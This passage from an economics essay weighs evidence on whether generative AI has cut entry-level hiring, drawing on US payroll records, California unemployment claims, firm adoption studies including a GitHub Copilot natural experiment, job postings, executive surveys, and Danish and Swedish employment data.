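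Tucker finds that in most sectors of the economy, early-career employment is lower and hires are fewer where exposure is higher. This suggests that the overall result isn't due only to a bad few years in the handful of sectors that make up most of the top quintile.

The speed of the drop is harder to explain. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and the Census Bureau's *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024) estimated that only 3.7 percent of firms were using AI in September 2023. Some employers may have held back on recruiting because they expected AI to do the work soon, and some employees were surely using ChatGPT before their firms reported any use, but AI probably had little effect on hiring in early 2023. The Stanford economists' results also suggest a later start, since with their broadest controls the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024.

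Another study, which shares an author with *The Bottom Rung*, compared each local industry with the same industry in other states. It tested for job losses where AI exposure was higher and found "essentially the opposite". The two results are compatible if the job gains went to older workers.

### Why the hiring rate recovered

Tucker reports that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. The rate is hires divided by employment, and it rose mostly because employment had shrunk.

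Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people aged 22 to 24. Each quarter, a fifth of these workers leave their employers or turn 25, and employers hire 200 replacements. Then employers cut hiring to 176 a quarter and keep it there.

| Quarter | Workers at start | Hires | Leavers | Workers at end | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 176 | 200 | 976 | 17.6% |
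| 4 | 941 | 176 | 188 | 929 | 18.7% |
| 7 | 911 | 176 | 182 | 905 | 19.3% |
| 10 | 896 | 176 | 179 | 893 | 19.6% |

After ten quarters, the hiring rate is almost back to 20 percent, but only because employment has fallen by about 11 percent. Employers still hire 24 fewer people a quarter than before. Employment will settle at 880 workers, when the 176 people hired each quarter equal exactly 20 percent of the workforce. The number of hires matters more than the rate to a graduate looking for work.

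### Comparing young workers with older ones

Tucker uses two designs to judge whether ChatGPT's release marks a real break. In one, an event study, Tucker compares the gap between more and less exposed cells in every quarter with the gap just before the release. A gap that was steady until late 2022 and widened from then on would be consistent with a break at the release. In the event studies, hiring fell immediately after the release.

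This doesn't rule out other causes that affected exposed industries at the same time, such as higher interest rates. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative employment decline. A triple difference partly addresses this problem by adding older workers in the same industries as another comparison group.

In an invented case, young people's employment falls by 10 percent in exposed industries and grows by 1 percent elsewhere, a gap of 11 points. Older workers' employment falls by 3 percent in the exposed industries and grows by 2 percent elsewhere, a gap of 5 points. The triple difference is what remains after subtracting the older workers' gap:

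(−10 − 1) − (−3 − 2) = −6 percentage points

A slump that hurt everyone in exposed industries would explain 5 of the 11 points, and the other 6 would be specific to young workers. But if AI had also reduced older workers' employment, the subtraction would remove that effect too.

The triple difference also weakens Tucker's result. It gives some evidence that trends in young people's employment, hiring and separations in exposed industries had already shifted relative to older workers' around the start of the pandemic. Part of the decline after 2022 may therefore continue a shift that began in 2020. Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons.

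Two measures still show a sudden fall when ChatGPT came out, even compared with older workers in the same industries. They are job gains, which count the growth in young staff at employers that are adding them, and backfill hires, which count the young recruits who replace people who have left. A slow trend dating from 2020 would not by itself cause a sudden fall in late 2022, so these falls are the best evidence in the paper that something new happened then. They don't identify AI as the cause, for the same timing reasons that apply to the drop in total hires.

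### What nearly complete records add

If jobs had only moved from ADP's clients to other firms in the same industry and state, the QWI would show no change. The 12 percent decline Tucker found therefore makes it unlikely that the ADP result only reflects which firms ADP serves. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab calls the raw patterns by age and industry in the government records broadly consistent with its own.

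Tucker's results agree with the ADP data more closely for exposed work than for less exposed work. In the ADP panel, young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent, while Tucker finds that employment in less exposed industries was stable, and the American Community Survey shows almost no growth in the least exposed jobs. The periods and groupings differ, but the weaker growth outside the ADP data is another reason to think that ADP's 19 percent shortfall, which is measured against employment keeping pace with less exposed jobs, is too large for the country as a whole. The comparison also makes an absolute decline in young people's employment in exposed industries more credible.

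Because the QWI have no occupation codes, they can't show whether job losses among young workers are concentrated in entry-level office jobs. Suppose a cell has 100 young workers, 60 of them in exposed occupations. If employment falls by 20 percent in those occupations and stays the same in the others, the cell loses 12 young workers. It also loses 12 if employment falls by 12 percent in every occupation. The first pattern would suggest AI and the second a general decline in hiring of young people, but the QWI would show the same total for both. The QWI also can't be used to check some of the strongest evidence in the ADP study, that losses are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks.

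Tucker's data also end about a year before Altman spoke, so they can't confirm that the decline continued into 2026.

### Graduates in exposed subjects

When records don't list occupations, researchers can use what people studied instead. Orr, Tucker and Warren (*Graduating Into Disruption*, 2026) scored college majors by the occupations their recent graduates usually enter, then used government earnings records to follow graduates before and after ChatGPT's release.

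The version the Census Bureau published in September 2026 focuses on the most exposed tenth of majors. Graduates in those majors became five percentage points less likely to be employed at first, and their initial full-quarter earnings fell by 13 percent, about as much as if they had graduated into a large recession. About half of the earnings loss came from lower earnings within the sectors that employ these graduates, and the rest came from a shift toward lower-paying sectors such as restaurants and retail. The effects shrink the longer graduates have been in the labor market, but they remain substantial for the most exposed majors.

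These results help explain why the general statistics show less disruption. Graduates who take restaurant jobs don't count as unemployed, and a serious setback in a tenth of majors barely moves the average for all graduates. The results also show a loss of earnings that ADP's base pay figures would mostly miss, since those compare people who already have similar jobs. But the divergence again begins right after ChatGPT's release, which raises the same doubt about whether AI could have had an effect so soon.

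### Unemployment claims in California

Unemployment insurance also produces records of people who lose their jobs. In California, people who were laid off through no fault of their own and earned enough beforehand can receive up to half of their previous pay, to a maximum of $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. Applicants choose their previous occupation from a list, so the claims include occupation data, which the QWI lack.

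Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, matched the occupations in unemployment claims to AI exposure scores. They found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations up to May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–2019, but the researchers do not consider the increase statistically significant. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), updated monthly, put claims from these occupations at about 49,800 in October 2026, slightly fewer than the month before.

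Among people with a bachelor's degree, monthly unemployment claims from occupations highly exposed to AI rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They had fallen to about 16,000 by May 2026, still above the pre-pandemic level. Claims from graduates in less exposed occupations rose less. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half after ChatGPT's release and remained high compared with the rest of the state.

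This is suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Claims follow the seasons and often peak in July, which exaggerates the rise from November to July.
- The researchers count claims without dividing by the number of people at risk, so some of the increase since 2019 may reflect growth in graduate employment.
- As Hyman and colleagues acknowledge, claims from more and less exposed graduates were already on different paths before ChatGPT.
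- Their comparison has only one figure per group and month, so it has no standard errors with which to judge whether a difference is due to chance.

They consider the comparison between the Bay Area and the rest of California some of their strongest evidence, because claims from exposed workers in the two places had not been diverging beforehand. But the Bay Area is where technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

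The occupation codes are also coarse. California's list uses an old classification that puts bookkeepers, bank tellers, secretaries, and stock clerks in a single category. That category's average exposure score is 0.533, above the 0.49 threshold for high exposure, so a warehouse worker who chooses it counts as highly exposed, even though stock clerks alone score 0.182.

Hyman and colleagues also checked whether unemployment claims reflect layoffs that employers attribute to AI. They examined six large employers that had announced such layoffs, dated between March 2024 and April 2025. Claims from these firms' workers had been around 100 a week, then rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, and roughly 58 percent of those affected filed within ten weeks. The tracker therefore detects large layoffs of exposed workers, but it would do so equally well if the employers were mistaken or less than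 candid about the reason.

### Whether the claims contradict the hiring data

Hyman and colleagues conclude that smaller staffs in exposed occupations reflect layoffs as well as slower hiring. Tucker, Atkinson and Yamco, and the ADP study all attribute the fall in employment among young workers mainly to slower hiring. These findings can all be true, partly because they concern different people. A graduate who has not found a first job cannot claim unemployment benefits, and many young workers who lose a job have not worked long enough to qualify. The California Policy Lab leaves people aged 16 to 25 off its age chart because there are too few of them for reliable trends. Claims from exposed occupations rose about equally across the age groups it does show, from 25 upward.

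Separations include resignations as well as layoffs, so they can fall while layoffs rise. Suppose 24 of a firm's 100 employees resign in one year and the firm lays off 4, for 28 separations. The next year, only 16 resign because the job market is weaker, and the firm lays off 6. Separations have fallen to 22 even though layoffs are up by half. Neither the QWI nor ADP's counts of who is still on the payroll distinguish resignations from layoffs, so lower separations among young workers do not prove that employers dismissed fewer of them.

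The extra layoffs in California look modest so far. Exposed graduates filed roughly 3,000 more unemployment claims in May 2026 than in November 2022, an increase equal to about 6 percent of all claims from highly exposed occupations. Most of the additional claims probably came from people too experienced for the entry-level jobs Altman was talking about.

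## Evidence from employers: AI adopters, job postings and stated layoffs

Payroll records and unemployment claims don't identify which employers use AI, so they can't show whether junior hiring fell further at firms that adopted it. Several groups of economists have now compared adopters with other firms, but their results conflict. One prominent study finds that adopting AI led firms to employ fewer junior staff, while another finds that the heaviest users employ more.

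### Firms that recruit people to introduce AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use job advertisements to identify firms that have adopted generative AI. They searched nearly 200 million US postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out those seeking someone to build generative AI into a firm's work. A firm counts as an adopter if it posted at least one such vacancy by March 2025. In the May 2026 version of the paper, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms qualify, which is fewer than 4 percent of the firms but 16 percent of the employment.

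The staff numbers come from LinkedIn profiles compiled by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Revelio assigns every job one of seven seniority levels, based on the job itself and the person's work history and age. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the bottom two levels as junior. This group makes up 55 percent of the staff at an average non-adopter, so it is much broader than workers aged 22 to 25.

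From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved similarly at adopters and non-adopters. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to. Junior employment also fell about 9 percent relative to senior employment in the same firms, so poor overall performance at those firms doesn't fully explain the decline. The decline was steeper in the junior jobs most exposed to AI, where employment fell about 7 percent relative to the least exposed junior jobs.

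Most of the decline came from reduced hiring. Compared with non-adopters, the average adopter hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter, while junior separations fell by 1.1. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in hiring at about 80 percent, which is probably far too high. They divide 4.0 by 5.06 junior hires a quarter, which appears to be the average for all firms, most of them small non-adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer hires would be a drop of a little over 25 percent in their junior hiring.

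The timing is harder to explain as an effect of AI. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted their first vacancy of this kind, so roughly one adopter in twenty had posted one when junior employment started to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior hiring early because they expected AI to take over the work, and because leaving posts empty costs less than laying people off later. If those firms overestimated AI, the decline may be temporary.

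In another test, they track junior employment before and after each firm's first AI vacancy. It shows no unusual trend in the two years before that date, starts to fall about two quarters after it, and is 8 percent lower after two years. This is better evidence that adoption itself matters, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms cut hiring in anticipation. If firms that adopted in 2024 had already cut back in early 2023, their junior employment should have been falling before they adopted.

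### Firms that spend heavily on AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) identifies adopters by their spending on AI. Kharazian and Stevens work at Ramp, which processes companies' card payments and bills, so it can see how much its clients pay AI vendors. A firm becomes an adopter when it starts spending at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The paper matches 21,559 US firms to Revelio's workforce records and ranks the adopters by AI spending per employee in those three months. The top third spent an average of about $34 per employee a month, and the rest spent less than $3.

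Over the two years after adoption, total employment at the heavy spenders was 10.2 percent higher than if they had grown like similar firms that had not adopted yet, and entry-level employment was 12 percent higher. The lighter spenders showed no statistically significant change in either. The title of Ramp's letter announcing the study, *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, is therefore too broad, though the letter specifies companies that "invest heavily".

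Entry-level staff in this study are those in the bottom two Revelio levels, which Hosseini and Lichtinger also use to define junior staff, so different definitions don't explain the conflict between the two papers.

The heavy spenders are very small firms, though. They average 27 employees, about 10 of them entry-level, while the lighter spenders average 193, about 100 of them entry-level.

| | Firms | Entry-level staff per firm | Entry-level staff in total | Estimated change |
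|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spenders | 1,664 | 9.9 | about 16,500 | +12.0% |
| Lighter spenders | 3,969 | 100.0 | about 397,000 | −1.7% (not significant) |

The firms with clear growth employed about 4 percent of the entry-level staff at all these adopters. A 12 percent gain at those firms is roughly 2,000 jobs, which a 0.5 percent fall at the lighter spenders would cancel. The estimate for the lighter spenders has a standard error of 1.8 points, so it is consistent with a fall several times larger than 0.5 percent. The study is good evidence that some heavy users of AI are hiring entry-level workers, but it doesn't show whether adopters as a whole gained or lost entry-level jobs.

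It is also doubtful that AI caused the growth. About a third of the adopters have venture capital behind them, compared with fewer than a tenth of the firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may hire and buy AI in the same month. Because adopters were growing faster even before they bought AI, Kharazian and colleagues compare them with later adopters instead of with firms that never bought it. But heavy spenders' total employment still differed significantly from that of later adopters in three of the eleven months they tested before adoption.

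The estimated gain in total employment is 32 percent after 18 months and 57 percent after 24, though the 24-month estimate is imprecise. Gains this large look more like the growth of newly funded companies than the effect of software costing $34 per employee a month. The gain is statistically significant in only one sector, information, which includes software, internet and media companies.

### Why comparisons with non-adopters can mislead

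A hypothetical start-up with 20 employees raises money and plans to hire 8 more. It also buys an AI coding tool, finds that it needs fewer programmers than planned, and hires only 6. A similar firm that raised no money buys no AI and stays at 20. The adopter has grown by 30 percent, so simply comparing the two firms would suggest that AI created six jobs, when it actually prevented two.

The bias can also go the other way. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters are much larger than the non-adopters and more often in technology and professional services, where many firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. If these firms were going to cut back on juniors anyway, the decline would look like an effect of AI. The paper reduces this risk by comparing firms in the same broad industry. It also finds that, before 2022, junior employment at adopters did not respond differently to unexpected changes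 in interest rates than at non-adopters.

The results also depend on what counts as adoption. Hosseini and Lichtinger would miss a law firm that buys a chatbot for every associate but never advertises for anyone to install it. Kharazian and colleagues would include that firm but miss one whose staff use only free accounts. Survey estimates also differ widely. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that 78 percent of US firms use AI, while the Census Bureau's estimates from December 2025 to May 2026 were between 17 and 20 percent. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) attribute such gaps to differences in how surveys choose respondents and define AI.

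AI may also affect firms that don't adopt it. If an accounting firm uses AI to win clients from a rival, it might hire five more juniors while the rival hires five fewer. Comparing the two would show the adopter gaining ten jobs relative to the rival, although the total hasn't changed. And if every firm in an industry cuts graduate recruitment equally because it expects AI to improve, comparing adopters with non-adopters won't reveal the loss. Neither paper's percentage can therefore be applied to the whole economy.

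### A natural experiment with GitHub Copilot

A better comparison needs firms that adopted AI when they did for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, identified such firms from the timing of software contracts. In January 2023, GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform where companies store and review their code, began selling these companies Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

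A large company's lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers all have to approve a tool like Copilot before the company can buy it. GitHub's customers already brought these people together for regular contract reviews, so firms with earlier reviews tended to get Copilot sooner. The review schedule was set before Copilot existed, so a firm's place in it should be unrelated to how many programmers the firm wanted to hire in 2023.

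One year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. Most firms would have made the same decision about Copilot with or without the review, so the effect on those that bought it because of the review must be larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate it with a ratio:

effect of adoption = change in hiring due to the review ÷ change in adoption due to the review

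For example, suppose 100 firms have a review, 20 of them buy Copilot because of it, and the 100 together hire 80 fewer people as a result. If the review affects hiring only through Copilot, those 20 firms account for all 80 fewer hires, an average of 4 each. Dividing the average drop of 0.8 hires per firm by 0.2, the share of firms that bought Copilot because of the review, gives the same answer.

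Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced technical hiring at the real firms by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Separations did not rise.

Two checks make other explanations less likely. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, so reviews alone do not seem to reduce hiring. Reviews after the launch had no effect on hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals, which a general hiring freeze would probably have reduced.

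This is the strongest evidence so far that AI itself has reduced entry-level hiring, but it covers only one kind of work and one product, at 5,414 multinational companies with an average of 8,000 employees. Some of the young programmers these companies did not hire may have found work at smaller firms. Others may have taken different technical jobs at the same companies, since junior hiring into roles with less coding did not clearly change. Before Copilot, 72 percent of these companies' junior technical hires went into jobs that are mostly coding, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption lowers that share to 52 percent.

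They also find that at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022 came from conditions that affected technical workers everywhere, so AI was not the main reason for it. Even at firms that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 percent in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024.

*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, published in Contemporary Economic Policy, reached the opposite conclusion about the same product. It found that adopters were around 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hires. But early adopters in Raymond and Dillon's sample were already hiring more people before Copilot launched, so this association could arise without Copilot creating any jobs. Raymond and Dillon's design avoids this problem, so it deserves more weight.

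| Study | Sign of AI use | Average size of firm | Result for junior staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertising for someone to introduce AI | 546 | Employment down about 9% after six quarters |
| Kharazian and colleagues, heavy spenders | Top third of AI spending per employee | 27 | Employment up 12% over two years |
| Kharazian and colleagues, lighter spenders | Other sustained AI spending | 193 | No significant change |
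| Raymond and Dillon | Buying Copilot because of a contract review | 8,000 | Hiring of software engineers down about 40% |

The findings may be compatible because the companies differ in size. Large companies could be recruiting fewer junior programmers while small, well-funded software firms recruit more. But large companies employ far more people, so a small percentage cut there can outweigh rapid growth at start-ups.

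All three studies in the table also rely on Revelio's data, which depends on people keeping their online profiles up to date. If recent graduates are slow to add a first job, junior hiring in the latest months would look weaker than it is. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded the profiles again in April 2026, a year after their data end, to catch late updates.

### Job postings

Job postings appear sooner than employment records and often list the experience required, so they are a popular source for news about entry-level jobs. In September 2026 the Center for an Urban Future, a New York nonprofit, reported that entry-level postings in computer and mathematical occupations in New York City had fallen by 49 percent since 2022. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*, presented this as proof that AI was destroying such jobs. In the article,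 Wilkins also blames companies reversing their pandemic hiring and doubts that entry-level jobs would recover if chatbots disappeared.

Comparing with 2022 makes the fall look worse, because hiring that year was unusually strong. Entry-level hiring in the city was much weaker in office support and finance, which are highly exposed to AI, but also in education and libraries. Teachers are in one of the three least exposed quintiles in the Stanford payroll study, so AI is unlikely to explain that part of the decline.

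National figures show a similar pattern. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2025 analysis by Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs, who later co-wrote the Ramp study. Simon found that US entry-level postings had fallen by more than 35 percent since January 2023, with the steepest fall in roles highly exposed to AI. Demand for senior staff in those roles had risen.

However, the gap between junior and senior postings may have begun to open before ChatGPT. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) finds that junior postings in exposed occupations fell considerably more than senior ones after ChatGPT's release. But the two had started to diverge in 2021–22, and the trend did not change when ChatGPT came out. Anyone comparing only the averages before and after November 2022 would wrongly attribute the difference to AI.

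A fall in postings is also a poor guide to how many people employers hired. One advertisement can fill twenty places on a graduate program, or none if the employer is only collecting résumés. Companies may advertise the same job on several sites, and they fill other jobs through internships or personal contacts without advertising. A rough calculation from the averages in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample gives about seven postings for every new hire that appears on LinkedIn. Recruits without a profile explain part of that gap, but with so many postings per hire, a small change in advertising habits could look like a large change in hiring.

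Employers can also change which jobs they label entry-level. When applicants are plentiful, an employer may ask for two years' experience for a job it would have given a new graduate in 2022. The job then drops out of the entry-level count and new graduates can no longer get it, but AI has not eliminated it.

Postings are more useful for showing what employers want junior staff to do. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched about 355,000 postings from 1,000 firms to the tasks in O*NET. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' junior postings relative to non-adopters', while senior postings showed no such change. The difference between the most and least exposed tasks was about 15 to 17 percentage points, which is only marginally significant but is what we would expect if AI were taking over beginners' work.

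Postings are also useful when researchers can compare them with hiring records. Raymond and Dillon find that Copilot adopters posted fewer technical jobs, but their vacancies stayed open as long as before. If these firms had been struggling to find suitable people, their vacancies should have stayed open longer, so the fall in hiring looks like a fall in demand.

### What executives say

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 90 percent of firms reported that AI had had no impact on employment over the previous three years, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study.

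The Census Bureau's survey of US businesses had similar results. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 66 percent of firms used AI to help people with their tasks, and only 2 percent reported that it had reduced employment. These are presumably shares of the firms that used AI, since fewer than a fifth of all firms did at the time.

These answers support Altman on mass elimination but are weak evidence about beginners. The missing hires in the Copilot study came to less than 0.2 percent of a firm's workforce each quarter. An executive at one of those firms could honestly report that AI had not affected employment, even though the firm was hiring 40 percent fewer junior software engineers. Executives may also not know what would have happened without AI, particularly if each manager asked for one fewer graduate.

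The averages may hide an effect at the firms that use AI most. Bonney and colleagues find that employment declines are associated with using AI in business functions and with operational investment in it. After accounting for both, they find no such association for workers' own use of AI in their tasks. In the Ramp study, by contrast, the heaviest spenders grew. But Bonney and colleagues also report associations, so a company that was already shrinking might have turned to AI to cut costs.

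Executives expect more change. On average, those in the four-country survey predicted that AI would reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees predicted that it would raise employment by 0.5 percent. US executives predicted a cut of 1.2 percent, according to the Atlanta Fed.

If that cut applied to all 148 million jobs in OpenAI's study, it would amount to about 1.8 million jobs over three years, or 49,000 a month, about three times the monthly loss that Goldman Sachs estimated for the year to spring 2026. That is a small share of total employment, but it could be a large share of entry-level jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the Stanford lab's payroll sample in November 2022. If firms made the whole cut by leaving junior jobs unfilled, roughly one in six of that age group's jobs would disappear.

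There is no reason to think the cuts would fall entirely on one age group. Executives' forecasts may also be wrong, and they leave out jobs at firms that don't exist yet. They are still relevant because executives decide how many graduates to hire.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that employers announce and tracks the reasons they give. According to Forkast, employers attributed 87,714 cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026, or 22 percent of all announced cuts. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a July article on a Chinese financial news site, cites a Challenger figure of nearly 50,000, which may be an older total.

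Even the higher figure is only about 0.06 percent of US jobs. It averages about 17,500 a month, close to Goldman's estimate of 16,000, but the two measure different things. Challenger counts announced cuts, regardless of what the employer does afterward or how many people it hires elsewhere. Goldman estimated the net effect on payrolls, including jobs that employers never created.

The meaning of "attributed to AI" is also unclear. Andy Challenger, a workplace expert at the firm, says AI has mostly not taken over the work of the people being laid off. Wallstreetcn reports his view that companies are moving money from salaries to computing power. A company that lays off staff to pay for servers can truthfully give AI as the reason even if no AI does their jobs, but whether AI "eliminated" those jobs in Altman's sense is debatable.

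Some employers may also use AI as an excuse for layoffs. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of the payments company Block, used AI as a rationale for laying off 40 percent of the staff, according to Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. Investors would probably rather hear that a company has become more efficient than that it hired too many people. The article contrasts Dorsey's explanation with the growth in the Ramp study, but average growth among small firms does not show what happened at Block. To check his explanation, outsiders would need to know which tasks the dismissed employees did and who or what does them now.

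Employers can also have an incentive to understate AI's role in layoffs. A bank that expects trouble with a union or its customers may call the same cuts a reorganization. The Commonwealth Bank, by contrast, was open about AI replacing some of its jobs. A count based on announcements could therefore be too high or too low, and it includes experienced staff as well as beginners.

The main limitation of layoff counts is that they leave out people whom employers never hired. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2023 Reuters report that IBM would pause hiring as it planned to replace 7,800 jobs with AI. A survey that asks workers whether they lost a job to AI would also miss most of the effect, because graduates who might have filled those posts never held them.

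## Evidence from outside the United States

Altman made his remark to an Australian audience and did not limit it to the United States, but most of the evidence so far is American. ChatGPT reached many rich countries at the same time, but their interest rates, employment laws and pandemic hiring booms differed. If AI is the reason American employers hire fewer beginners, a similar decline should appear in those countries. The Nordic countries are especially useful for checking this because their governments keep monthly records of nearly every employee.

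### Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links Danish employment records to a survey of who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey people in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including accountants, customer support specialists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded in late 2024. The records track monthly earnings, hours and occupations through December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

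The study first compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than non-users, but that gap existed before ChatGPT. The change in the gap since then was close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours. Even people who used chatbots every day had no detectable gain or loss.

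That result covers only people who were working in one of the 11 occupations in 2024, so it leaves out graduates who had failed to get into one. The second comparison, between workplaces, is more informative about beginners.

Humlum and Vestergaard find that early-career employment fell in several occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support, legal work and marketing, much as it did in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. Early-career workers' share of staff changed by the same amount at both, to within a third of a percentage point. Changes in hires and separations did not differ either.

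Exposure scores can't provide this kind of evidence against AI as the cause, because an occupation has the same score whether or not a particular employer uses AI. If two Copenhagen marketing agencies each cut their junior staff from 20 to 18, and only one uses chatbots, a study based on exposure would count all four lost jobs as part of the decline in exposed work. Comparing the agencies would suggest that a shared cause, such as clients with smaller budgets, better explains the cuts.

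Humlum and Vestergaard also calculate how much of the national decline AI adoption could explain. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots. If all of them had suffered the largest loss that the estimates allow, the early-career share of employment would have fallen by

0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

The actual fall between October 2022 and December 2024 was about 0.6 points, so adoption could account for at most a little under a quarter of it. This limit is useful but looser than it sounds, because early-career workers made up only about 8 percent of employment. A loss of a third of a point, or about 4 percent of their jobs, could have gone undetected at the encouraging workplaces.

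The comparison could miss an effect in other ways. About 41 percent of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison is between heavier and lighter use rather than between AI and no AI. Employers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve would also reduce the difference, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge. They sampled workplaces that still had staff in these occupations in June 2024, so a company that had already closed its whole support desk would not be in the customer support sample.

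In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, often moving into IT support or clerical work, where employers don't require a particular qualification. This is mildly encouraging for newcomers, because chatbots may help inexperienced people do jobs they could not have done before. Alternatively, people who have just changed jobs may have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

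A second Danish study conflicts with the first on what happens at firms that adopt AI. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) is a presentation by three economists at Denmark's central bank, given at a Bank of England conference in June. They used an official survey of about 4,000 firms and monthly employment data from 2018 to 2025 to compare firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry and size class that never did. Two years later, employment at the adopters was about 8 percent below its earlier trend. The shortfall came from reduced hiring and fell mainly on workers under 30 and the highly educated. Average hourly wages did not change.

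The shortfall is measured against each firm's own earlier trend, so the adopters did not necessarily shrink. The estimate depends on whether the growth before 2023 would have continued, which is doubtful for firms that expanded quickly during the pandemic. When Bonin and colleagues reweighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters in size, pay and hours before 2023, the shortfall rose to about 14 percent. The direction stayed the same, but the size evidently depends on the method.

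An 8 percent shortfall is hard to reconcile with Humlum and Vestergaard, who rule out a change of more than 2 percent in total hours at workplaces that encourage chatbot use. The two studies define adoption differently. The central bank's survey covers any AI a firm used by the start of 2024, while Humlum and Vestergaard asked employees about chatbot policies at the end of that year. I give more weight to Humlum and Vestergaard on chatbots because they measured chatbot use directly and the central bank study is still in progress, but the disagreement is unresolved.

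The central bank economists find no clear sign of harm to young Danes as a whole. They suggest that AI is spreading slowly enough that people who aren't hired by firms adopting it can find work at other firms. In that case, the adopting firms would offer fewer junior jobs, but the total number in the country would not fall.

### Sweden

*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest foreign counterpart to the Stanford payroll study. It uses the monthly declarations that Swedish employers file for every employee. It divides occupations into quarters by exposure to generative AI and compares the most exposed quarter with less exposed jobs at the same employers.

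By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in Sweden's most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5 percent relative to less exposed ones. On the same measure, employment fell by 4.9 percent for those aged 26 to 30, with smaller falls at older ages, and rose by 1.3 percent for workers over 50. Only 13 percent of young people who first appeared in the records in 2023 were in the most exposed quarter of occupations. If that share applied to all young workers, a 5.5 percent loss would be about 0.7 percent of their jobs.

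The timing of the Swedish decline fits AI better than the timing in the American hiring records, where Tucker found an immediate drop. Most of the decline for the youngest Swedish group came in 2024 and 2025, when many more employers were using AI, so the average over the whole period since ChatGPT's release is only 1.0 percent. Lodefalk and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if the change had begun in July 2022, and found little movement until after 2023.

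Before ChatGPT, employment trends in every age group already differed between jobs more and less exposed to AI. In the two youngest groups, employment had been growing faster in the more exposed jobs, so extending that trend would predict a gain rather than a loss. However, the loss could still reflect the end of a hiring boom.

Swedish law may also make young workers more vulnerable, because its job protections favor employees with longer service. If demand for programmers fell for any reason, employers would have grounds to lay off the newest ones first. Comparing workers within each employer accounts for cuts that affect the whole company equally, but not for cuts confined to its programmers. The study has no data on which employers use AI, so it can't repeat the Danish test. Lodefalk called the results "preliminary" in a news article from Örebro University.

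Job postings show a different pattern from employment. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so Lodefalk and colleagues could check which event the fall in postings followed. In 4.6 million postings from the country's largest recruitment site, the fall began when rates rose, in exposed and less exposed occupations alike. After the rate rise, postings in the most exposed occupations fell by about 12 percent relative to the rest. The further relative fall after ChatGPT was about 6 percent and not statistically significant.

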